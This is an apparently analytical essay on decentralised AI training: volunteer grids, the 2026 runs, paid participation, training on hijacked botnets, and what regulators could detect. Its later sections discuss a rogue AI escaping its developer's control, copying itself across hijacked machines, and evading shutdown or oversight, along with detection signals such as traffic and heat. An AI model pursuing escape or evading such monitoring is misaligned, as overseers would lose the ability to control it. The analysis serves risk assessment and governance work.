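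Folding@home shows how fast a volunteer grid can grow when people have a strong reason to join. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the project began simulating the coronavirus's proteins, and in less than three months it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) explain in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that many people felt helpless and were glad to have something they could do. By April 2020 the project reported 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

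By October 2025, Folding@home was running at about a hundredth of the speed it reached during the COVID-19 pandemic, most likely because the emergency had passed. An AI project would struggle to find a cause that motivates as many people, and it would have to keep them volunteering for months.

The peak figure of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s is also uncertain. Zimmerman and colleagues put the peak at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, from about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. Much of the difference probably comes from how operations are counted. Folding@home publishes both the operations its devices perform and an "x86" figure, which estimates how many operations ordinary processors would need for the same work. In March 2020 the x86 figure was about twice the device figure. If 2.43 × 10^18 is an x86 figure, the devices performed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second, which is close to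 the lower estimate.

The lower estimate is also indirect. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices that took part during a three-day window and assumed that each ran at a speed below that of a card released before 2015, which biases the estimate downward. But they counted a device that ran for an hour the same as one that ran for three days, which biases it upward.

These operations don't convert directly into training, so the number of cards is a better guide to training power than the number of operations. Protein simulations mostly use 32-bit arithmetic on a card's general-purpose circuits, while training mostly multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers, for which recent cards have special circuits. On an RTX 4090, those circuits double the rated speed, so a folding pool with modern cards would have more power for training than its own figures indicate. But training would reach only about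 a fifth of the rated speed, the 4.8 million processor cores would add very little, and many cards would have too little memory.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI compared decentralised training with the largest training runs of the time. It estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest of these runs.

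By Epoch AI's count, though, decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, and it concluded that decentralised training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

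The 20-fold trend is a weak basis for a forecast because it began with very small runs. A run 600,000 times smaller than 6 × 10^23 FLOP takes 10^18 FLOP, which a single RTX 5090 could do in under three and a half hours. Much of the growth came from a one-time move from small experiments to serious training runs.

To see how far the growth might go, Epoch AI looked at other large networks. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do this much in 100 days:

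2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At the higher estimate of its peak speed, Folding@home could do about as much computation in 100 days as the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. This assumes that the peak lasts all 100 days and that every operation counts towards training. The lower estimate gives about 9 × 10^24 operations. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs per month (*Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). That data centre could do the volunteers' 100 days of work in about a day and a half. Lee expected the largest data centre to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026.

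Epoch AI's other comparison is with Bitcoin. The machines that secure the Bitcoin network guess numbers, and their owners earn new coins when a guess is correct. The network made about 943 exahashes (943 × 10^18 guesses) per second. Each exahash per second of capacity cost about $30 million to build, so the whole network cost nearly $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

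The comparison is about money, because Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a model. It is even less informative about home computers. The $30 million figure comes from IREN, a publicly listed mining company, and includes buildings and power supply as well as machines. Mining is also an ideal job for scattered hardware, because each machine works alone and anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly. Bitcoin is good evidence that rewards can attract tens of billions of dollars of equipment for such a job. Training is much harder to divide and to check, so the same rewards would probably attract less.

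From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, enough for the current rate of growth to last three to six years. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Three to six years would fit fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap to the frontier was closing. A decentralised network growing 20-fold a year would reach even the Bitcoin-sized limit in late 2028. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would have reached about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 16 times more than that limit. Epoch AI's figures therefore support its conclusion more strongly than its reasoning did.

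Many AI chips are also outside the biggest data centres. Epoch AI put the world total at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, with less than 2% at the largest site. It estimated separately that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 1% of the world total, if each ran at 400 trillion FLOP/s.

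Chips that the leading developers don't use may be in use elsewhere. Other companies bought or rented most of them for their own work, and would want at least the market price for them. Epoch AI also thinks that a decentralised project could get only a fraction of the stock.

### The runs of 2026

The decentralised runs since 2024 are still far below Grok 4. For Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B, a model by Nous Research, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the totals:

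| Run | Reported | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience 40B (first run) | 2025 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 times as much |

Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest decentralised pre-training run to date. It used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had about sixteen months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. To stay on the 20-fold trend from the end of 2025, a decentralised run would have needed about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, more than twenty times as much as Covenant-72B used. Unless a far larger run went unnoticed, the trend has not held. Two runs are little evidence for a growth rate, though, and a single ambitious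 project could still change the estimate considerably.

The gap in speed between Covenant AI's network and a frontier data centre was also larger than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the data centre. At that speed, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in about six days, but the run took about three months. Its average speed was therefore closer to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 5,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI's figure may be the chips' rated speed rather than the speed they achieved in training.

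The leading companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so the size of the largest current training runs is uncertain. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and estimated that the computing used in frontier runs had grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020. If fivefold growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

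One donor supplied more computing than any of these networks. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, is training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which it uses for each token. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing, and pre-training was due to end on 1 December. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), gives a total of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months on 11 NVIDIA systems with 72 chips each.

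That is more than five times as much computing as Covenant-72B used and nearly 90 times as much as Pluralis-8B used, and it came from 792 chips. To match it, volunteers would need to run about 9,500 RTX 4090s nonstop for 100 days at 20% of peak. An open project that needs this much computing may find it easier to persuade one rich donor than thousands of owners of expensive graphics cards.

### How many cards a frontier run would need

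Suppose a volunteer grid tried to match Grok 4 in 100 days. The speed it needs is

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

An RTX 4090 at 20% of its peak speed does 33 trillion FLOP/s, so the grid needs about 1.8 million of them running continuously. That is more than six times as many graphics cards as Folding@home had at its largest, and most of those were much slower than a 4090.

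If the cards are available 68% of the time, as SETI@home's computers were, the number needed rises from 1.8 million to 2.6 million. Training many separate copies of a model also wastes some computing. If that doubled the work, the grid would need more than 5 million cards. Using newer RTX 5090s would lower the starting figure only a little, to 1.4 million.

A surge in volunteers like that of 2020 would still give a grid a lot of power if everyone who joined had a good card. If Folding@home had 280,000 RTX 5090s running constantly at 20% of peak, it could do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. This is the most favourable realistic comparison for volunteers. It combines the largest surge in the history of volunteer computing with a card that cost $2,000 at launch.

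Training projects have attracted far less interest so far. Avraham and colleagues counted only 612 distinct clients, by internet address, that tried to join Pluralis-8B, and 208 of them got in at least once. Pluralis-8B turned away 99.98% of requests, but most were repeated attempts by the same machines. Contributors ran 330 nodes in total, so at the same rate all 612 clients might have brought about 970. If all the nodes had cards like the contributors' and nobody ever left, they could have done about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, matching the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

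More volunteers might have applied if the run had offered more places and set lower requirements. Few home PCs met its memory requirement, and some owners may not have applied because the run was already full. Even so, a frontier run would need nearly two thousand times as many cards.

### Paying people to take part

A project that can't attract enough volunteers can pay for computing power instead. Covenant-72B's participants earned Bittensor's digital currency. Lidin and colleagues credit these rewards with bringing in new participants quickly when others left.

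Even with payment, the team saw partway through that it had too few participants to process the planned amount of text on schedule. It extended the run by holding the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. Paying in a currency whose price changes also makes the supply hard to plan, because the same reward can be worth much less a month later.

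Home users already own their cards, so if they were paid to take part, they may accept little more than the cost of electricity. An RTX 4090 running at its rated power of 450 watts for 100 days uses 1,080 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $160 at 15 cents each. For 1.8 million cards, the bill would be nearly $300 million. Volunteers on unpaid computing grids pay for their own electricity, often without noticing how much it costs, but a paid project would have to cover it before participants earned anything.

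Data centres use far less electricity for the same work. At 20% of peak, the RTX 4090 does about 73 billion FLOP per joule. An H100 rated at 700 watts and running at 400 trillion FLOP/s does about 570 billion, nearly eight times as much. The purchase price of an H100 can outweigh the savings on electricity, but the chip can run all day and doesn't depend on volunteers' goodwill. Higher rewards therefore tend to attract people who buy or rent professional equipment, as happened with Bitcoin. Covenant-72B required servers with eight B200s from the start.

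Small rewards have done little to expand ordinary volunteer computing. BOINC users can earn Gridcoin, a digital currency for scientific computing, or enter prize draws through Charity Engine, but BOINC has only 131,000 active computers.

Pluralis Research hopes to pay contributors with a share in the model. No participant is meant to hold all the layers, so nobody could run the finished model alone. Users would have to go through the network, which could charge a fee and divide the income. Pluralis-8B did not really test this, because the company ran nodes in every stage and could assemble the whole model itself. Contributors would also need to believe that the model will earn money, which is hard to promise for a model of this size when people can download much stronger ones for free.

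## Training on machines without their owners' consent

Someone who can neither attract volunteers nor pay for computing power could take over other people's machines. A criminal group might train a model on a botnet, or an AI that has escaped its developer's control might use one to train a more capable successor. Either would need roughly the resources used to train Pluralis-8B: many graphics cards with plenty of memory, good connections and several weeks. The training would also depend on the owners not noticing or not caring.

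### Why hijacked computers mine cryptocurrency

Criminals who hijack computers for their processing power usually use them to mine cryptocurrency. Mining needs almost no communication, because a machine only has to receive a short description of the current puzzle and report its rare correct guesses. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) measured the traffic of Bitcoin, Bytecoin and Monero miners and found that the miners send far less data than computers that store a currency's full records. The Monero miner's typical outgoing packet was 66 bytes.

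Mining also works on weak, unreliable hardware. Ordinary processors can mine Monero, so the attacker doesn't need graphics cards. If an owner wipes a machine, the attacker loses only its future guesses. Mining brings in money almost immediately, while a training run earns nothing until it has produced a useful model. Even then, the model would be worth little to a criminal, because much better models than Pluralis-8B are free to download.

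Defenders can still detect mining because its small packets arrive in a recognisable rhythm. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* trains a program to identify miners on a company's network from the packets' sizes and timing. A node training an AI model produces far more traffic for defenders to analyse.

### A training node's daily traffic

The bandwidth budget for a contributor to Pluralis-8B was 113 or 186 Mbit/s, depending on the number format used for averaging. Over a whole day, the higher figure comes to

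186 × 10^6 bits/s × 86,400 s ÷ 8 ≈ 2.0 terabytes

in each direction, and the lower one to 1.2 terabytes. These are ceilings, because the budget treats averaging as if it never stopped. In the actual run, each node sent about 1.5 gigabits for averaging once every 16 minutes or so, which is only 1.5 Mbit/s on average. The steady traffic of activations and their gradients adds 40 Mbit/s at the budgeted pace, or about 18 Mbit/s at the pace contributors really achieved. Avraham and colleagues show the same pattern for one of their nodes, which used little of its bandwidth except in short bursts during averaging.

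For comparison, OpenVault's *Upstream Ascending* (2026) reports the measured traffic of American households in the second quarter of 2026:

| | Average upload rate | Upload per day | Upload per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training node, 32-bit budget | 186 Mbit/s | 2.0 TB | 60 TB |
| Training node, 16-bit budget | 113 Mbit/s | 1.2 TB | 37 TB |
| Training node, budget with averaging spread out | 42 Mbit/s | 450 GB | 13.5 TB |
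| Training node at contributors' actual pace | 19 Mbit/s | 210 GB | 6.3 TB |
| Household with fibre | 0.29 Mbit/s | 3.1 GB | 94 GB |
| Household with cable | 0.18 Mbit/s | 1.9 GB | 58 GB |

Even at the slowest pace in the table, a node uploads over a hundred times as much as the average cable household. Household uploads are growing by 19% a year, but at that rate they would take more than 25 years to catch up.

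The average cable connection in OpenVault's data uploads at 47.3 Mbit/s, or at most about 510 gigabytes a day, which is too little for either of the full budgets. At the contributors' actual pace, training would constantly use two fifths of the upload capacity, and every 16 minutes an averaging round would use the rest for about 50 seconds. The household would probably notice this as stuttering video calls.

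An internet provider could notice it too. Only 0.23% of cable subscribers upload and download more than 5 terabytes a month in total. High usage alone isn't suspicious, since TV Technology's *Study* reports that a third of fibre customers used at least 1 terabyte a month in early 2026. But most of that is downloads. Cable households download 11 times as much as they upload, while a training node sends roughly as much as it receives. Someone backing up a large video collection could produce similar traffic for a few days, but usually not for 40 days.

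These figures apply to a model split by layers. Methods that rarely synchronise can send much less data, so a machine with low traffic could still be training. But those methods normally require each node to hold the whole model, which for 8 billion parameters rules out nearly every home PC an attacker might take over.

### What the owner would notice

Training would also keep the machine's graphics card busy. An RTX 4090 running at its rated power gives off 450 watts of heat, about as much as a small heater, and adds about $1.60 a day to the electricity bill. Its fans would be audible in a quiet room. The model would fill most of the card's memory, so a game might run badly or fail to start.

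In the closest real case, software from ESEA, a company that sells anti-cheating services for online games, began mining bitcoins on its customers' graphics cards in 2013. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013), the mining lasted from 12 to 30 April and ran only while the customers were away from their computers. WeLiveSecurity's *PC gaming service fined 1m for serving up bitcoin mining malware* (2013) reports that users discovered it anyway, when they noticed that their graphics cards were still working while the machines were idle.

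ESEA blamed one employee, whom it fired, and denied the state's allegations when it settled. The Register's *Gaming co ESEA hit by $1m fine for hidden Bitcoin mining enslaver* (2013) puts the number of PCs at 14,000 and the proceeds at $3,700, or about 26 cents per PC. The settlement was for $1 million, but ESEA had to pay only $325,000 unless it broke the rules again within ten years.

These attackers had an advantage over most because their victims owned graphics cards and had willingly installed the software. The mining still lasted less than three weeks, under half the length of the Pluralis-8B run, and it used almost no bandwidth. However, gamers watch their hardware more closely than most people do, and undiscovered cases don't appear in the record.

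### Volunteer software without permission

Unauthorised use of volunteer computing goes back to the 1990s. In June 1999 David McOwen, a computer administrator at DeKalb Technical College in Georgia, installed the software of distributed.net, an early volunteer project, on the college's machines. He thought this would do some good, according to Salon's *Distributed.outrage* (2001). The state demanded $415,000 in damages, based on the supposed cost of the bandwidth, according to distributedcomputing.info's *Distributed Computing Project Politics*.

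The outcome was much milder. The Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002) reports a guilty plea to eight felony counts, with probation, 80 hours of community service and $2,100 in restitution. The restitution was half a percent of the original demand. Plea bargains lower such sums for many reasons, but the demand was hard to reconcile with software that computes for hours on very little data.

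In a larger case, the IT director of a school district in Higley, Arizona, installed SETI@home on about 5,000 of the district's computers and collected credit for the work over nine years, according to Governing. The Christian Science Monitor's *School IT director loses job over space alien hunt* reports that the district said the program had overloaded its network and burned out 2,300 processors. The district expected to spend $1.2 million on the clean-up, including an audit of all its technology.

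The claim about the network is doubtful. If all 5,000 computers ran constantly and each fetched a half-megabyte job every two and a quarter hours, they would together download about 2.4 Mbit/s. That is a small load, though it might cause trouble for a school with a slow connection. The same number of training nodes would together upload nearly 100 Gbit/s if each matched the rate of Pluralis-8B's contributors.

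The Higley case is the best evidence that unauthorised computing can last for years on thousands of machines. But the work was compute-bound, and the person who installed the software was also the one who should have caught it. An outside attacker training a large model would have neither advantage.

### The BOINC malware of 2024

In the summer of 2024, criminals used malware disguised as a browser update to install the BOINC client, according to Huntress' *Fake Browser Updates Lead to BOINC Volunteer Computing Software*. The malware connected the client to servers posing as Rosetta@home, a genuine protein research project. On 15 July, one of the fake servers listed 8,453 computers and another listed 1,579.

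This looks like a small-scale version of the threat model, but the computers did no work. A month after starting, both servers still showed that they had never issued a task. *Abusing BOINC*, by a second security company, Arctic Wolf, also found no tasks on the fake project. The operators couldn't have earned Gridcoin this way either, because only approved projects qualify.

Huntress could not establish the attackers' motive. BOINC lets a server send programs to a computer and run them, so the attackers may have wanted a harmless-looking way to control machines remotely. They might also have planned to sell other criminals access to the machines. Either explanation fits the evidence better than an attempt to build a computing grid.

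The disguise was not very effective. BOINC's administrators were discussing the abuse on their forum by 26 June, 11 days after the fake servers started. BOINC is rare on business computers, so Huntress recommends that companies investigate whenever it runs, especially if it runs under another program's name. The fake servers' lists of connected machines were also open to view, so the researchers could count the machines.

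### Large botnets and weak hardware

Mining botnets have reached sizes that volunteer projects rarely match. Retadup, which security researchers discovered in 2017, infected more than 850,000 PCs, mostly in Latin America. SecurityWeek reports that over 85% of the victims had no security software beyond what came with the system. According to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Retadup also distributed ransomware.

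The Retadup botnet could be shut down because all the infected PCs took orders from the same servers. In July 2019, French police, with help from the FBI and the security company Avast, replaced those servers with one that made the malware delete itself, according to SC Media's *Authorities free 850,000 machines from grasp of Retadup worm*. A training run that depended on central services, as Pluralis-8B did, would have a similar weakness. A run without them would still need its nodes to find each other, so one captured machine could lead investigators to many more.

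Smominru, another mining botnet, has been harder to remove. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 500,000 Windows Machines Infected with Monero Mining Software* reports that it had infected more than 526,000 Windows machines, mostly servers, and earned about 8,900 Monero, worth at least $2.8 million at the time. Researchers had followed it since May 2017. *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) found that it infected 90,000 machines in August 2019 alone.

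A botnet can therefore last many times longer than a 40-day training run, but individual machines join and leave it. A quarter of Smominru's victims were reinfected after removing it, and its operators deleted rival criminals' programs from the machines they took. This turnover hardly affects mining, but in a system like Agora, every replacement node would spend about seven hours catching up before its work counted.

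The hardware is the bigger problem. Harpaz gained access to one of the attackers' servers, which recorded details of each victim. Most victims were small servers with one to four processor cores, and only a little over 200 of the 90,000 had more than eight. About 85% ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008, which were already a decade old.

If all 90,000 had four cores, and each core managed the 3 GFLOP/s typical of BOINC's volunteers in 2018, the botnet's combined speed would be

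90,000 × 4 × 3 × 10^9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s

That equals about 13 RTX 5090s running at 40% of their peak. Carefully written matrix code could run several times faster than the benchmark that produced the 3 GFLOP/s figure, but even a tenfold gain would only bring the total to 130 cards. Training would also require exchanging data among 90,000 machines instead of 13 cards.

Harpaz didn't count graphics cards, but small, old servers rarely have one suited to training. Gaming PCs are better targets, though most of their cards have less than the 24 gigabytes of memory Pluralis-8B required. If one gaming PC in fifty has such a card, which is a guess, a botnet the size of ESEA's would contain 280 of them. If they were all RTX 4090s running nonstop at 20% of their peak speed, they would match the speed of the Pluralis-8B run. But few of those PCs would have the 80 gigabytes of main memory the run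 also required, and few owners would leave them on for 40 days.

Training a small model on stolen computing power is therefore conceivable, though difficult, and training a frontier model this way is not realistic. Matching Grok 4's training in 100 days would take 1.8 million RTX 4090s. If one gaming PC in fifty has a suitable card, the attacker would have to control 90 million gaming PCs, about a hundred times as many machines as Retadup had.

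### The argument about rogue AIs

Writers on AI safety forums have argued since at least 2012 about whether an AI could survive and grow on scattered hardware. *Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a forum essay, predicts that hackers will soon run language models across botnets, because training over the internet has already worked. The malware in this scenario rewrites its own code when antivirus software starts to remove it, and has enough machines to run several 405-billion-parameter models.

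The prediction does not really depend on distributed training, since running a model is much easier than training one. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes, which requires at least 34 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. With 50 milliseconds per link, each token takes about 1.7 seconds and a 500-token answer takes 14 minutes, which a patient attacker could tolerate. But if one gaming PC in fifty has a suitable card, an attacker would have to hijack about 1,700 of them to run each copy of the model, and a copy stops whenever one of its 34 nodes goes offline without a spare.

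The essay proposes splitting the internet into smaller networks and disconnecting power plants and other critical systems. The only reply objected to this remedy but did not dispute the forecast. It said that people who want safer power plants should first listen to those responsible for running them.

Other forum discussions consider an AI that obtains hardware by any means, including buying or renting it. Those who take the threat seriously point out that large numbers of gaming cards and data-centre chips are in private hands, mostly untracked, and that some companies rent out servers with hardly any identity checks. Even a determined group of governments might struggle to shut down every copy of the AI, just as police rarely eliminate a hacker network completely. The more careful proponents claim only that such an AI would be hard to get rid of. They don't expect it to control 5% of the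 world's chips or rival a large developer.

Sceptics mostly argue against a stronger claim, that a rogue AI could keep up with the leading developers. They argue that it would have far less computing power, so it would need to be extraordinarily good at improving itself, and that the more copies it ran, the easier they would be to find. Stopping it from committing crimes for money might be hard, but stopping it from spending the money on computing power would be easier. Some sceptics add that a rogue AI would struggle to earn enough to pay for its servers, because it would compete for hardware with companies that run better models at lower cost. The usual reply is that future models may do the same work on much cheaper machines.

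One participant in these discussions also estimated how bandwidth would limit a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 20 servers, each with eight H100s. With connections of 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, the chips would do useful work perhaps a quarter of the time, which the participant considered borderline. Home hardware would do far worse. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill more than 400 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and a token would take over 20 seconds just to pass through them all.

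Much of the disagreement depends on whether the leading developers slow down. A rogue AI on scattered hardware would fall further behind every month if they kept advancing quickly, but an agreement to slow down would give it time to catch up, and fear of that could make the agreement harder to reach. Sceptics reply that governments able to enforce a slowdown could also keep most hardware away from rogue AIs.

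### Easier options than training from scratch

An attacker who wants a capable model has little reason to train one on hijacked PCs, because running a downloaded model with 8 billion parameters takes one good graphics card and almost no bandwidth. An AI that can run on such a card could likewise copy itself to many machines and run on each one separately.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a new purpose, also fits on one machine. With adapters, the original weights stay fixed, so the card stores gradients and optimiser data only for the small added part. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes at most

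6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^7 ≈ 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

which an RTX 5090 can do in about an hour and a half, compared with about nine years for pre-training on 500 billion tokens. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards or train it to write fraudulent emails therefore doesn't need a grid.

Criminals can avoid the shortage of suitable cards by renting servers with stolen money. If an H100 costs $3 an hour and sustains 400 trillion FLOP/s, the computation needed to train Pluralis-8B would take about 21,500 hours and cost $65,000. Smominru's operators had earned enough from mining to pay for that more than 40 times, though their machines would have been nearly useless for training. Even a criminal who already has a large botnet would do better to mine with it and rent servers for training.

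This option is also limited, because at the same price a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about a billion dollars, far more than any botnet described here has earned. It would also need tens of thousands of chips for months, and the companies renting them out would be much better placed to notice than the owner of a gaming PC.

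## What regulators could see of a scattered training run

A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and a building holding them is hard to overlook. Many proposed AI rules depend on this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power rather than data or algorithms. Governments can detect large training runs because they use so much electricity, and can restrict who gets advanced chips through export controls and licences. The number of operations used in training also gives a rough measure of how capable a model might be.

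Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Power companies already meter this use, and Ansari adds that infrared imaging can reveal a data centre's heat. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

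Regulators also have few owners to watch. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, computing-policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a possible international agreement that relies on this concentration. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, and ban training runs above a set number of operations.

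Some legal texts are written for computing at a single site. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 Gbit/s. An earlier Senate bill, published by GovInfo, defined a covered data centre as a set of "physically co-located machines". According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a 2026 Senate bill would require facilities of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their power and water use.

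Pluralis-8B was far below all of these limits. Its cards had a combined peak speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1/2,500 of the executive order's limit, and together they drew roughly 50 kilowatts. A much larger grid could also escape such rules. The 1.8 million RTX 4090s needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days would draw about 810 megawatts, but each card would add only 450 watts to its owner's electricity use.

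How much a project can hide from regulators by scattering its training run therefore depends on who owns the machines and whether the project needs publicity. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for training on machines that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. Epoch AI calls both "decentralised", which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

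### A company that links its own sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could train a model using 10 gigawatts of power spread across several sites. The plan uses 23 sites near existing American gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

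This would solve a power problem but hide very little. Even the smallest site would use twelve times the power that would trigger disclosure under the 2026 Senate bill. By Epoch AI's figures, it would also do about 6 × 10^20 operations per second, six times the limit in the revoked order. The company would need grid connections, building permits and permission to lay fibre across state lines. In the Transformer article, the analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

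A regulator would have to add up the computation done at every site to know the size of the run. Some laws already base a company's duties on the total operations used to train a model, so dividing the work among more buildings doesn't change those duties.

### Open networks

A project that needs strangers' computers has to advertise for them, so regulators could learn that it exists. In December 2025, Epoch AI could name the main networks: Prime Intellect's platform, Nous Research's Psyche, the Pluralis dashboard and Covenant AI's Templar. But its estimate of Templar's speed was about fifteen times the average speed of the Covenant-72B run, so a regulator who knew about a run could still misjudge its size.

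Both large runs of 2026 were open to the public, but they left different records. Pluralis Research made applicants identify themselves, and a regulator could have asked the company for their details. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a blockchain, which keeps a public history of accounts and payments, but the accounts don't have to show real names.

Stopping a run is a separate problem from seeing it. Pluralis Research could have ended its run by switching off its own nodes, because only they held the first and last stages of the model. In the Covenant-72B run, every node held the whole model, so participants would have kept a recent copy if Covenant AI had withdrawn. Barnett argues that once a model exists, governments may never be able to verify that every copy is gone.

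Kryś and colleagues worry most about networks with no coordinator, where no one could turn the training off. They found in 2025 that no training system had fully eliminated its coordinator, though some developers were aiming to. The 2026 runs had not done so either. For example, when Covenant-72B had too few participants, its team changed the training schedule for everyone.

A developer who wants to hide a training run can't recruit volunteers publicly, but still needs as many chips as any other developer. Barnett suggests countering hidden runs with limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, closer tracking of small clusters, and intelligence work, but accepts that tighter limits would make monitoring more intrusive.

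### Run sizes and legal thresholds

The main laws and proposals use the number of training operations to decide which models need the most oversight. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which compares with them as follows:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in early December 2026 | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 | In force | One fifth as much |
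| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | In force | 21 times as much |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Enacted | 210 times as much |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10^26 | Proposed, since revised | 210 times as much |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise, according to the text of the AI Act on ai-act-law.eu. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, dates the rules for general-purpose models to August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan reports in *The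 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The Commission can also change the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would put open networks even further below it.

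*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, gives the lower EU threshold as 10^23. Providers of models above it must supply technical documentation and a copyright policy. Covenant-72B is above this threshold and Pluralis-8B is below it. The Act exempts some open-source models from the documentation duty, so a network that publishes its model freely may have few added duties when it crosses the lower threshold. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the higher category if it considers the model dangerous enough.

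American states have set a higher threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions as nearly identical. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in Congress on 4 December, none of which is law. One is a revised FRONTIER Act, whose July version used a threshold of 10^26 operations, as did a 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

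These thresholds cover few models. CSIS counted three known models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data in May 2026, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. If the largest open runs grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach the higher EU threshold in early 2028 and the American one in mid-2029. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 35,000 RTX 4090s running constantly at 20% of their peak. No training project has attracted nearly that many, but Folding@home had eight times as many graphics cards in 2020.

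A fixed threshold also becomes less informative as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a run the size of Covenant-72B could, in three years, produce a model that would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train with 2026 methods. That figure is above the higher EU threshold, but the run itself would use only about a twentieth of the threshold.

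### Who counts as the developer

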